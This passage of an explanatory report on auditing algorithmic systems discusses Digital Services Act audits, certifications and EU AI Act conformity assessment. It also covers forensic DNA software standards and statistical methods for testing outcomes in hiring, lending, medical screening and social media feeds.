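| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Some of this may be real progress, since platforms had a year to respond to recommendations. But the second year also included four new services, and X's figures came from a different auditor. The table omits duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, so a platform under investigation can look better because its most doubtful practices are not counted. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, only 30 per cent of services received a fully positive opinion, and 17 per cent received no conclusion.

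The overall opinions are even harder to interpret. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although only 6 per cent of opinions on individual duties were negative. X received no negative opinion on any individual duty, but BDO gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram for the same reason.

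Auditors were most critical of routine tasks that they could check case by case. One such task is promptly telling people what the platform decided about reported content and how to appeal. In the second year, 43 per cent of opinions on this task were negative, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. These failures affect users, and auditors who found them did more than confirm that a policy existed. One auditor also gave a negative opinion on a platform's endless scrolling and time-limited offers, so auditors can give opinions on harmful design.

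After receiving a negative audit opinion on the protection of minors, Pornhub again refused in its 2026 risk assessment to verify the age of all its users. It argued that doing so would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated it non-compliant for the second year running, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

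### How far the Commission relied on audits

An auditor's negative opinion carries no penalty. The Commission must make its own legal findings, though it can use an audit as background. By KPMG's count in January 2026, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Three of those investigations had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine.

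That fine was the €120 million that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 for the misleading design of its blue checkmark, a deficient public archive of advertisements and barriers to researchers who wanted data. The Commission had published its preliminary findings on the checkmark in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out. When it imposed the fine, it had not yet decided whether X had broken the rules on systemic risk, the subject of FTI's most serious criticisms.

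The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In the first year of audits, AliExpress's auditor, KPMG, had given no opinion on how the company assessed and reduced systemic risks. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok was also in breach of the Act. Neither Albert nor KPMG identifies a penalty that began with an auditor's finding.

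According to Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, the Commission and national authorities spent a year searching the first set of reports for the most common risks. This may influence which platforms they investigate, but outsiders can't see whether it does. Auditors tend to withhold conclusions once an investigation opens, so the Commission often gets the least help from them in the cases it cares about most.

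### Could the first auditors have gone further?

Auditors and platforms have a reasonable defence. The duties were new, and nobody had settled what counts as a "diligent" risk assessment or an "effective" safeguard, so the Commission might later have rejected any threshold an auditor invented. The auditors' industry group also argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that an auditor hasn't seen. And recommendation systems change constantly, which is partly why KPMG couldn't vouch for TikTok's settings over a whole year.

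This defence is strongest for open-ended questions, such as how much a feed may distort public debate before an election. It is weaker for factual questions, because an auditor doesn't need a benchmark to find out whether a privacy setting stays on or how many personalised advertisements a teenage account receives. Holznagel also finds nothing in the Act that lets auditors skip duties under investigation. EY did so with 14 provisions for Facebook, even though it reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. FTI, working under the same law in the same year, gave opinions anyway.

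The second year of audits gives the defence some support. KPMG reports that auditors never relied on internal controls alone when they examined recommendation systems. They did at least some "substantive" testing, which in accounting means checking individual items directly. This can consist of reading records, so it doesn't necessarily test outcomes. Platforms had also built more formal processes for assessing risk. But EPD's *The Digital Services Act* reports that two civil society groups compared the first and second sets of risk reports and found "no meaningful evolution" in how platforms dealt with threats to elections and public debate.

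A lack of benchmarks is largely no longer an excuse in audits of how platforms protect minors. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines under which asking users their age is no longer enough. The guidelines aren't binding, but KPMG staff, writing in Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, expected auditors to use them as a benchmark in the third year. In the reports published since late November 2026, most companies compare their practices with the guidelines. Meta, whose auditor had accepted users' stated ages two years earlier, wrote that it had "fully integrated" the guidelines. An auditor could now test that claim by opening accounts as a child would, including some with a false date of birth.

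## What do standards, certificates and conformity assessments prove about a system?

Auditors under the Digital Services Act publish an opinion on each duty. A company that buys an AI system usually sees much less, perhaps a certificate or a list of standards on the seller's website. How much the buyer can learn about the system from these depends on what the assessor inspected.

### Management systems, controls and products

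ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. It calls for an AI policy, named responsibilities, procedures for assessing risks and impacts, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. A certification body reads the organisation's documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures. Two companies with the same certificate can sell products of very different quality, because the certification body assesses how they manage AI rather than how well each product works.

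A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, such as who can reach customer data and who must approve a change to the software. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, sets the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over several months, which can expose failures such as former employees who can still log in. But a company can secure its model and properly approve every change to it even if the model is biased.

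In a product test, a tester gives the system inputs and compares its outputs with a criterion. The result applies to the version tested and the cases the tester chose. The table shows how all three apply to the bank from the earlier example.

| Check | What the assessor inspects | A sentence it could support | A sentence it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Policies, responsibilities, records of risk reviews | "We have a procedure for reviewing AI risks, and our staff follow it." | "Our lending model is fair." |
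| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Controls, and evidence that they worked | "From January to June, only authorised staff could change the model." | "The model's scores are accurate." |
| Product test | One version's outputs on chosen cases | "This version refused 10 per cent of past borrowers who had repaid." | "It refuses 10 per cent of all applicants who would repay." |

The bank could truthfully publish every sentence in the third column even if it had used its model to deny loans to 400 immigrants who would have repaid them. The first two documents are still somewhat useful to a buyer, because a product test goes out of date when the developer changes the model, and good procedures make it more likely that someone will test the new version.

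An assessment with a narrow scope can mislead buyers even when it is done well. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system, and wants reports to state what the assessor left out. Desai runs Schellman, which sells these assessments, and so has an interest in the article's call for qualified assessors, but the advice on scope would help buyers whichever firm they used.

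### When a developer may assess itself

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells or starts using a "high-risk" system. The requirements cover data quality, human oversight, accuracy and security as well as paperwork. *Article 43*, on the European Commission's website, sets out who checks compliance.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing | The developer |
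| Biometrics, if the developer has fully applied official European standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices | Whoever those laws require |

The bank's credit model belongs in the first row. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out three checks for self-assessment. The developer verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it built and monitors the system as documented. No outsider has to approve the result before the system goes on sale.

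The underlying requirements are stricter than this procedure. The Act requires test data to be sufficiently representative of the people the developer intends the system to be used on. A careful bank would have to consider whether the data covers applicants without a credit record, but a less careful one could decide that its past borrowers were representative enough, and no outsider would contradict it before launch. An authority could still investigate later and order changes.

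A notified body has more power to find problems. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can demand more evidence or further tests. If the developer's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. It can see the training and test data where relevant, but it gets access to the trained model only after other reasonable means of checking the system have failed. If the system falls short, the body must refuse a certificate. If the training data is at fault, the developer must retrain the system before applying again.

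A system can therefore fail this outside assessment, and failing has consequences. Whether the assessor would detect a real problem depends on how readily they accept the developer's own tests. An assessor who accepted the bank's test on past borrowers would not be required to run another.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that adding high-risk AI to a regulated product doesn't by itself require an outside assessor. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards. Those manufacturers can still do so if they also follow AI standards, or specifications the Commission issues in their place, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

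The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other listed uses. Under Article 43, it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. To judge how well self-assessment prevents harm, it would need evidence about what happened to people after developers assessed their own systems.

### Harmonised standards and the timetable

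The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to "harmonised standards". The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it requests these standards from recognised European organisations, reviews them and publishes references to those it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. If a system conforms to one of the accepted standards, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" makes a developer's legal position much safer, although an authority can still show that a system breaks the law.

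The standards are late. The Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026. The organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, was ready, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

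EN 18286 covers the developer's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and links it especially to Article 17, the EU AI Act's rule on quality management. A developer that follows the standard therefore gains a presumption that its procedures comply with the Act, but no presumption that its system is accurate or unbiased. *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), from the UK standards body BSI, describes the standard less carefully as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", which readers could easily take to cover the whole Act.

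An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, because EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard in October. EN 18286 doesn't let developers of biometric systems avoid a notified body either, because they can do so only under standards for the system itself. All of them will need a notified body unless those standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, arrive in time.

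The rules for the listed uses, like the duty in Article 27, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The amending regulation confirms that a type of system already on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale without a new certificate as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A vendor that started selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 might not have to assess it for years.

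### How DNA software passed a weak standard

Most of the European standards are unfinished, so the best evidence on how an audit standard works in practice comes from US forensic science. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use to compare DNA mixtures from crime scenes with a suspect's profile.

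The software calculates a likelihood ratio. For a mixture from three people, it might be

*LR* = *P*(DNA results if the suspect and two unknown people contributed) / *P*(DNA results if three unknown people contributed)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed, not that the suspect is 1,000 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. The analyst must first estimate how many people contributed, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio considerably.

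Before a laboratory uses the software in criminal cases, it must carry out a validation study, which Jin and colleagues treat as an audit. The study is partly meant to establish the range of DNA samples the laboratory can analyse reliably. Two federal courts have excluded results because the samples fell outside that range, but a court can do this only if the laboratory has defined it.

In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these studies. A federal court has since counted compliance with it and another set of guidelines in favour of admitting the software's results. Complying with the standard can therefore help laboratories in court, much as anti-discrimination policies helped employers in Edelman's research.

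Jin and colleagues found five reports in a public repository, two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. The reports ran to more than 280 pages and covered different versions of one program, STRmix. The researchers listed everything ASB 018 says a laboratory "shall" do, read ambiguous requirements as leniently as possible and searched each report for a passage that could satisfy each requirement. All five could count as compliant. The researchers then compared the reports with the standard's aims, which they had reconstructed from its text and an official factsheet.

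| What the standard's authors appear to have wanted | What the text requires | What a laboratory can do and still comply |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the software and the analyst together | "Include" an evaluation of the analyst's inputs | Change an input and see whether the ratio rises or falls |
| Results judged against criteria set in advance | "Address" accuracy and three other measures | Report the results without defining an acceptable level |
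| Enough samples, of the kinds found in real cases | Perform "sufficient" studies | Choose any number without justifying it |
| Limits on which samples the laboratory will analyse | Nothing explicit | Advise analysts to be careful |
| Records that let outsiders check the work | Document the study | Describe the samples vaguely |

The Palm Beach and Maryland tests left out an important source of error because they gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case doesn't know. In the second New York study, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some of the true contributors whom the software missed were in such mixtures.

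Maryland found that up to 1.3 per cent of results pointed to someone who hadn't contributed, and up to 16 per cent missed someone who had. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but never stated in its report what error rates it would have considered too high. Maryland used one four-person sample to check whether repeated runs gave similar answers, while New York's second study used eight samples with two to five contributors each.

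No laboratory used the errors it found to rule out any kind of DNA sample. One New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", and Colorado advised analysts to "exhibit caution" in similar situations. Some laboratories decided to treat weak ratios, for example those between 0.001 and 1,000, as inconclusive. This keeps errors with weak ratios out of court, but a false ratio of a million could still reach a jury.

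The study shows what ASB 018 permits on a lenient reading, and a real assessor might be stricter. Of the five reports, only Maryland's claimed to comply with the standard, and three predate it. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the standard required laboratories to change very little. The five reports may also be unrepresentative, since STRmix's makers say 91 US laboratories use it. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, but the study quotes the reports and the standard closely, so readers can check much of the argument. The study doesn't show that STRmix gave a wrong answer in any particular case.

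Jin and colleagues recommend that standards state who must do each task, the minimum work required and the steps that later requirements depend on. For example, a standard could require each laboratory to set its own acceptable error rate before testing. A laboratory could then fail its own test, which was practically impossible in the studies Jin and colleagues read.

### Combining procedures with tests

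Some newer schemes examine both how an organisation works and what its system does. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, developed a prototype at Carnegie Mellon University. They call it "assurance" because they use "audit" only for checks on a system's outcomes. The prototype has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life
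- interview questions for each group, including managers, developers, users and affected communities
- a rubric that grades both the process and its results against best practice
- a template for a report that recommends improvements

The assessor compares what people say in interviews with data, models and experimental results. At the bank, an assessor could ask the lending staff which applicants the model tends to reject, then check whether the developers had tested it on those kinds of applicants. An assessor who saw only the policies or only the test scores could miss a gap in the testing.

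The researchers tried the prototype on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing. They also interviewed experienced practitioners. They report early evidence that the process is usable and can identify problems specific to a system, but that it needs to be flexible and its timing matters.

This is weak evidence of effectiveness, partly because the researchers ran both trials themselves. They define effectiveness as a causal link between using a method and getting the intended result, which two trials without a comparison can't establish. They acknowledge that experts doing a one-off audit might find similar problems, and call for larger and longer studies. Their "outcomes" are mainly products of development, such as models and experimental results. Testing the housing tool's outcomes would require following the applicants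 to see who got a home.

The AICPA and the company AIUC now offer SOC 2 examinations together with certification to AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, according to Desai. The certification includes technical tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), which assessors repeat every quarter. If a vendor changed an agent's underlying model the day after a test, customers could rely on an outdated result for about three months, compared with a year under annual testing.

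The combined scheme could support a claim such as "the vendor's controls worked from January to June, and the agent passed these tests in June", but not a claim that the agent is safe in a customer's setup, where it may have different instructions and access to different data. Desai calls the scheme promising but adds that better methods can't make results credible unless the assessors are competent and independent. The scheme's value will also depend on whether the tests resemble real use and whether vendors that fail them lose their certificates.

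### The case for and against standards

Standards save money. A vendor with 200 customers, for example, can commission one SOC 2 report instead of answering 200 separate questionnaires. Many organisations also lack the staff or money to design their own assessment, as Kim and colleagues point out. In the European Union, the lack of standards and delays in national oversight made compliance more burdensome than expected, according to the EU's amending regulation.

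A shared minimum also gives outsiders requirements they can check a company against. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, ANEC, a European consumer organisation that helped develop EN 18286, values the standard because it translates legal duties into practical, verifiable processes. This is an advantage over a general duty to manage risk, which a company can interpret as it likes.

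Standards can also make systems easier to compare, but only if they specify what to compare. Maryland tested STRmix on 17 five-person mixtures and New York's second study used 40, and both could count as compliant with ASB 018. A judge who knew only that both complied couldn't tell which had tested more mixtures.

The main objection is that a weak standard can make matters worse by officially endorsing ordinary practice. Jin and colleagues trace this risk to the common advice that standards should suit the people who use them. A standard that laboratories can meet without changing anything will be popular but accomplish little. Greater specificity doesn't always help, since New York City's median rule for hiring tools is very specific and can still hide a large gap.

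Much therefore depends on who writes the standard. Jin and colleagues want the drafters to include people with a reason to look for gaps, such as defence lawyers in the case of DNA software. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the European drafting process includes such people. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Most of those standards are still in draft, so the drafters have time to replace words like "address" and "consider" with requirements that a developer could fail.

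## How can an audit test outcomes?

A requirement that a developer could fail is useful only if someone can run the test. Auditors can test a loan model, a job agency or a video feed in broadly the same steps:

1. Name the harm and the people exposed to it.
2. Choose an outcome that someone can measure.
3. Choose what to compare it with.
4. Obtain the data.
5. Decide, before seeing the results, what would count as failure.
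6. Test the whole decision process, including the people in it.
7. Repeat the test when the system or its surroundings change.

Mistakes in the first two steps are the hardest to repair, because every later figure then describes the wrong thing.

### Choosing the outcome

In 2019 and 2020, the auditing firm Eticas examined a model that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country so that local offices could find those who needed help. The report was never published, but *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) gives its main findings without naming the country.

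Caseworkers received the score as a measure of a child's vulnerability. The developers had tried five targets and chose the one the model predicted best, which was entry into a programme that separates children from their families. But many children suffer serious harm without entering that programme, because places are limited, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. A model could predict separations perfectly and still fail to identify these children.

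The reported measure of performance, an "area under the curve" of 0.94, was also misleading. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who enters the programme than to one who doesn't. It doesn't depend on how rare the event is or on where officials set the cut-off for an alert. About 3 children in 1,000 entered the programme. The system suggested alerts for roughly the top 5 per cent of scores, and at that cut-off it caught 73 per cent of them. For every 100,000 children, that works out as follows:

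| | Enter the programme | Don't enter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |

The model missed 81 children and raised 4,781 alerts for children who never entered the programme. A caseworker who heard that it was "94 per cent accurate" would not expect either result.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue from cases like this that auditors should evaluate impacts rather than models. A model can pass a benchmark and still work badly for the people it scores, for instance because official records leave out many migrant children. The most informative evidence is what happened to people afterwards, but developers have no incentive to collect it and deployers often lack the means.

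They are convincing about the goal, since even the 73 per cent only compares the model with its own target, and a test of impact would have to measure whether children were safer after an alert. But Eticas made some of its most useful discoveries by examining the model and how its developers had built it. For example, it found that the system scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the developers had left them out of the training data. Following children for years might have revealed that predictions for this group were bad, but it would not have explained why.

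Convenient outcome measures can mislead in hiring too. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment software, points out that clicks and applications reflect a mixture of which jobs a platform showed people, which ones they liked and which they were qualified for. The review links each kind of evidence to the strongest claim it can support. For example, a system that correctly judges pairs of résumés and jobs may still fail to find the good candidates in a large database, and one that completes a recruiter's task may still select people who can't do the job.

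### Choosing a comparison

Whether an auditor would notice the harm to immigrants at the bank in the earlier example depends on the comparison.

| Comparison | What the auditor compares | What it would find at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Refusals of good payers under the old rule and under the model | The gap between immigrants and residents narrows from 50 to 45 percentage points |
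| Matched groups | Immigrants and residents with the same credit history | No gap |
| Paired test applications | Two invented applications that differ only in nationality | No gap |
| Random assignment | Repayment by a random sample of refused applicants, who get loans anyway | About 72 per cent of the immigrants repay, and 36 per cent of the residents |

The first row is the most misleading. Under its old rule, the bank refused half of the creditworthy immigrants and none of the creditworthy residents. With the model, it refuses 55 per cent of these immigrants and 10 per cent of these residents. The gap narrows from 50 to 45 percentage points only because the bank now refuses more residents, and nobody without a credit record benefits. A before-and-after comparison can also pick up the effects of unrelated changes, such as a recession.

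With matched groups, everything depends on what the auditor matches. Matching on credit history removes the very thing that keeps immigrants out.

Paired tests are good at detecting whether a decision-maker reacts to a trait itself, and researchers used them for this purpose in the field experiments on employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 language models. They invented 24,024 pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real US job advertisements. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview.

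Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, only the White candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black candidate did in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. An earlier experiment with about 83,000 applications to large US employers found a gap of 1.6 points.

This tests a model with one particular prompt, not any employer's hiring process. A paired test also gives both candidates the same qualifications by design, so it can't detect a requirement that fewer members of one group meet, which is why the bank would pass it.

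Random assignment gives the clearest evidence about cause, since only chance decides who gets which treatment. It is also the hardest to arrange.

### How many people does a test need?

In the New York example, a hiring tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. An auditor can't be confident from these numbers that the tool favours men at all. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one sample to another:

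*z* = (0.50 − 0.40) / √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.4

Here 0.45 is the selection rate for men and women combined. By convention, an auditor rules out chance at the 5 per cent level only if *z* is at least 1.96. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap of 10 percentage points or more in either direction would still turn up in about 16 per cent of samples.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people needed. For two groups of equal size, the number in each is

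*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60) / (0.50 − 0.40)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it is real. Slightly different versions of the formula give up to about 390 people per group. With only 100 per group, an auditor would detect a true gap of 10 points about 30 per cent of the time. A company could improve its odds of passing by keeping the sample small.

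*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) gives a similar warning about models that predict student performance. Their test sets rarely exceed 2,000 students, so a small measured bias may only mean that the test was too weak, and researchers may need to pool data from several institutions. In New York, however, pooling could hide one employer's results, so auditors who pool data should also report each site separately where its sample is large enough.

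Very large samples create the opposite problem, because even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. The four-fifths rule ignores sample size, and *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that the rule isn't an appropriate statistical test. A careful auditor reports the size of a gap and its uncertainty.

Someone also has to decide how large a gap is too large. Singh and colleagues suggest that auditors might use the unfairness of the existing process as the tolerable level. The bank's existing process has a gap of 50 points, so the model would pass. A stricter tolerance requires more data if the auditor must show that the gap exceeds it. An auditor would need about 1,540 people per group to show that a true gap of 10 points is above a tolerance of 5 points.

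Medical research suggests that fixing the criterion in advance matters a great deal. In 2005 medical journals began to require researchers to register their trials as a condition of publication. A study by Kaplan and Irvin, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite, found that 57 per cent of large, publicly funded heart trials had positive results before registration became mandatory and 8 per cent did afterwards. This is itself a before-and-after comparison, and the treatments available later may have been harder to improve on. But we would expect a sharp fall if researchers had previously been choosing the most flattering outcome after seeing their results.

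### Testing the people as well as the software

An outside auditor usually starts by assuming that a system is fair and looks for evidence against it. Singh and colleagues note that an internal auditor who wants to conclude that a system is fair might instead start by assuming it is unfair. A small sample then makes it harder for the company to show that its system is fair.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that put the burden of proof on the new AI system. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each image. The AI helped radiologists find suspicious areas and determined whether one or two of them would read an image. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers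 that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers decided beforehand that AI must not raise this rate by more than 20 per cent.

The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI passed because the upper end of that range is just below the limit of 1.20. The range also includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

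The trial tested radiologists and software together. A model's accuracy on its own can't predict the joint result, because people may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and their habits change as they use the system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with these changes. Suppose doctors make the following share of correct diagnoses:

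| Situation | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| They have never had the system | 80% |
| They use it for the first time | 86% |
| They have used it for months | 78% |
| They lose it after months of use | 75% |

A short trial would show a gain of 6 points. After months of use, the doctors have begun to accept the AI's mistakes, and the gain has become a loss of 2 points. The last row shows that they have also become worse at working without the AI.

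Wang and Baiocchi propose separating these effects by giving some staff the system throughout, giving others no access, and starting or stopping access for the rest at different times. Many trials instead randomise case by case, so a doctor sees advice for one patient and not for the next. This can bias the result, because a doctor who is used to the advice may also diagnose differently without it.

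### An audit of a whole hiring process

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) follows its candidates through the whole process, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so one person may appear many times. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, which sells audits, but the paper states what the data can't show.

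The first step was to map the process and note what the agency couldn't see at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | What the agency can't see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | Whether anyone checked its requirements for bias |
| 2 | The agency assigns it to an analyst | How one analyst's decisions compare with another's |
| 3 | The analyst chooses search terms | Which terms the analyst chose |
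| 4 | The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial platform | How the platform ranks people, and which filters the analyst used |
| 5 | The platform returns matching profiles | Whom it left out |
| 6 | The analyst picks a shortlist | The reasons for each choice |
| 7 | The employer interviews and hires | Most of what happened after the shortlist |

Galdón-Clavell then calculated impact ratios with significance tests, for all vacancies and within groups such as salary bands, and compared the registered candidates with official labour force figures.

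Over the whole process, men and women appeared to do equally well. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the agency doesn't systematically collect information after the shortlist, so the hiring figure depends on the weakest records. At the shortlist stage, there were gaps in some kinds of job but not in others.

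| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did worst where jobs were full-time or better paid. In real estate and architecture, they made up 27 per cent of matched candidates but under 15 per cent of the shortlists, while in healthcare their share rose. In 15 of the 20 sectors, women's share didn't change significantly between matching and shortlisting. The vacancies matched to women offered a minimum salary €1,147 lower on average than those matched to men, and the minimum was also lower for women within 15 sectors. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3 per cent of men and 10.4 per cent of women.

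The causes of these gaps are unclear. The records contain nothing about qualifications, skills or experience, and they don't separate the platform's influence from the analysts'. Galdón-Clavell argues that the full-time gap can't reflect women's preferences, because analysts did the matching. That doesn't seem to follow, since an analyst may have known which candidates wanted part-time work.

The results for small groups are weaker. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates in 3.5 per cent of cases, against 11.9 per cent for men, but only 285 records were for non-binary candidates. The agency forwarded none of these candidates to employers, but it forwarded only about 0.5 per cent of Spanish candidates, and at that rate it would forward nobody from a group of 285 about 23 per cent of the time. The figures for candidates from outside the European Union seem inconsistent. The paper reports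 a subgroup of 242 and a forwarding rate of 0.077 per cent, but one person out of 242 would be 0.4 per cent.

The most striking gap is that people aged 55 and over make up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force, but none appear in the data. Someone may have removed them when cleaning the records, or the service may never have reached them. An impact ratio can't show this gap because calculating one requires people in both groups, so only the comparison with labour force figures could reveal it.

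Galdón-Clavell also argues that an audit of overall rates, like those in New York, would have cleared the agency. The comparison is inexact because New York's auditors examine the step where software selects people. They would have struggled to calculate a ratio for that step in Barcelona, since nobody recorded whom the platform left out.

The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, although no one documented any attempt to reduce it. The overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18 to 9 per cent. Halving both sexes' rates would have left a gap of more than 3 points, so women's relative position improved as well. An auditor who visited only once would have reported a large or small gap depending on the year.

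### How quickly findings expire

Social media feeds change faster than job agencies do. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated earlier tests of what shapes a TikTok user's feed, one of which was more than three and a half years old (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). They ran automated accounts in pairs, each with a control and an account that differed from it in one respect, such as its location, how long it watched certain videos, or whether it liked videos or followed creators. Each account watched up to 250 videos in each of four sessions.

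The earlier researchers had found that following a creator affected the feed most, but in the new test, watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. Feeds had also become more varied, with the average similarity between the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically falling from 35 per cent to 10 per cent. About 36 per cent of videos matched an account's interests, which was still within the earlier range of 30 to 50 per cent.

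TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but there are other explanations. In one earlier study, some accounts watched videos that matched their assigned interests for a smaller share of their length than other videos. In the new test, Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok and found that most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because the website doesn't register them as the app does. The algorithm may never have received those signals.

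The results also depended on the measure. By a strict measure of shared hashtags, feeds in different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. By a looser measure, they were around 65 per cent similar, compared with 80 to 90 per cent within the United States.

Repeating the tests took about nine person-months. One earlier team's code was incomplete and another's had disappeared, while TikTok kept changing its website. TikTok banned five of the accounts during the study and 15 afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to stop testing there. Audits would take much less work to repeat if researchers published working code and the videos their accounts had seen, and if platforms allowed test accounts for legitimate research.

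A software update can also make a finding obsolete. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later that Gao and colleagues tested, nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no clear gap. The study's only model from 2023 had the opposite bias. A single model is weak evidence of a general reversal between generations, but if an employer's vendor had switched from that model to one of the nine, the direction of bias would have reversed, perhaps between two yearly audits.

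The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its screening software. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, version 2.1 gives the highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening detects, up from 87.1 per cent. In the trial, that score determined which images two radiologists would read. The newer version may well work better, but the trial didn't test it.

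An auditor should repeat a test when the model or cut-off changes, or when the system is used on a different group of people. Barcelona's results also support regular monitoring, because the gap there changed without any documented cause.

### What outcome tests miss

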